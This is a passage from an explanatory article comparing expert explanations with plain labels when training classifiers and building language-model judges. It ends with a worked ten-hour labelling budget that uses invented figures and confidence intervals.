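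The choice of which examples to explain may matter more than how many are explained. Joshi and colleagues tried explaining only 5% of their training examples. Accuracy on the longer film reviews was 92.4% when they chose the 5% at random and 96.5% when they chose examples on which no word had much influence on the classifier. The second result was slightly higher than with every example explained. Explaining 15% or 50% gave lower accuracy than 5% under both methods, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the pattern.

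### Marked passages and language-model judges

All of these studies comparing reasons with more data trained a classifier on marked words, passages or parts of an image. Some of the classifiers were small networks trained from scratch on the task. Others were early language models, which had already been trained on general text but couldn't follow written instructions. None of the studies gave a written explanation to a modern language model and asked it to judge someone's work.

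That difference could make reasons worth less or more. A modern model doesn't need an expert to point out that "hurt" is negative, and on familiar subjects models can infer usable reasons from labels, so much of what the older classifiers gained from marked words is no longer worth paying for. But a judge can learn from one written sentence that finance excludes cancelled orders, which it couldn't learn from a highlight over a line of SQL. Even from thousands more pathology reports, a model can learn only what is in the reports and their labels.

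The numbers of examples also differ. Few evaluators could get 96,679 more expert verdicts at any price, and a prompt has room for only a few dozen cases. In MemAlign's comparison, which is the most relevant, the slight advantage of written feedback over labels shrank as examples accumulated, much as the returns did in the older studies.

The exact ratios from the older studies are therefore of little use for planning. The break-even rule still applies, because it depends only on time and results. Incomplete reasons are probably as much of a problem as before, since a judge given "wrong filter" in its prompt cannot recover what the expert left out.

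### A budget for ten expert hours

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has ten hours of an expert's time to build and test an automated judge of database queries. A plain label takes two minutes and an explained one takes five, so the expert can produce 300 plain labels, 120 explained labels or a mixture. In each case, the evaluator uses 50 of the labelled queries to build the judge and keeps the rest as a held-out set for testing it.

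Suppose the judge then agrees with the expert on 80% of the held-out queries. The expert fails a fifth of them, and the judge catches about 80% of those fails. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Plan | Cases for building the judge | Held-out cases | Agreement | Recall on fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 50 plain | 250 plain | 75% to 84% | 67% to 89% |
| Explained labels | 50 explained | 70 explained | 69% to 88% | 52% to 92% |
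| Mix | 50 explained | 175 plain | 73% to 85% | 64% to 90% |

If the expert explains every verdict, too few cases are left to test the judge properly. A recall of 52% and one of 92% would lead to opposite decisions about whether to use it. The mix gives the judge the same number of explained cases, and its intervals are only slightly wider than those for plain labels, because measuring agreement requires only the expert's verdicts. Reasons for the held-out cases would not make that measurement more precise.

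Reasons for a few held-out cases are still useful for checking whether the judge fails queries on the right grounds. If the expert explains ten of the held-out cases in the mixed plan, she has time for 15 fewer cases in total. That reduces the held-out set from 175 cases to 160, but the interval for agreement is still 73% to 85% after rounding.

The evaluator could also keep 175 plain labels for testing and use the other 125 to build the judge. This takes the same ten hours as the mix and measures agreement equally well, so the remaining choice is whether to build the judge from 50 explained cases or 125 plain ones. The break-even rule applies to that choice with c = 2.5.

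To test both judges on the same held-out set, she would need the expert to label 75 more queries, which would take another two and a half hours. Only a large difference would then be conclusive, since even 200 held-out queries are too few to firmly establish a five-point gain.
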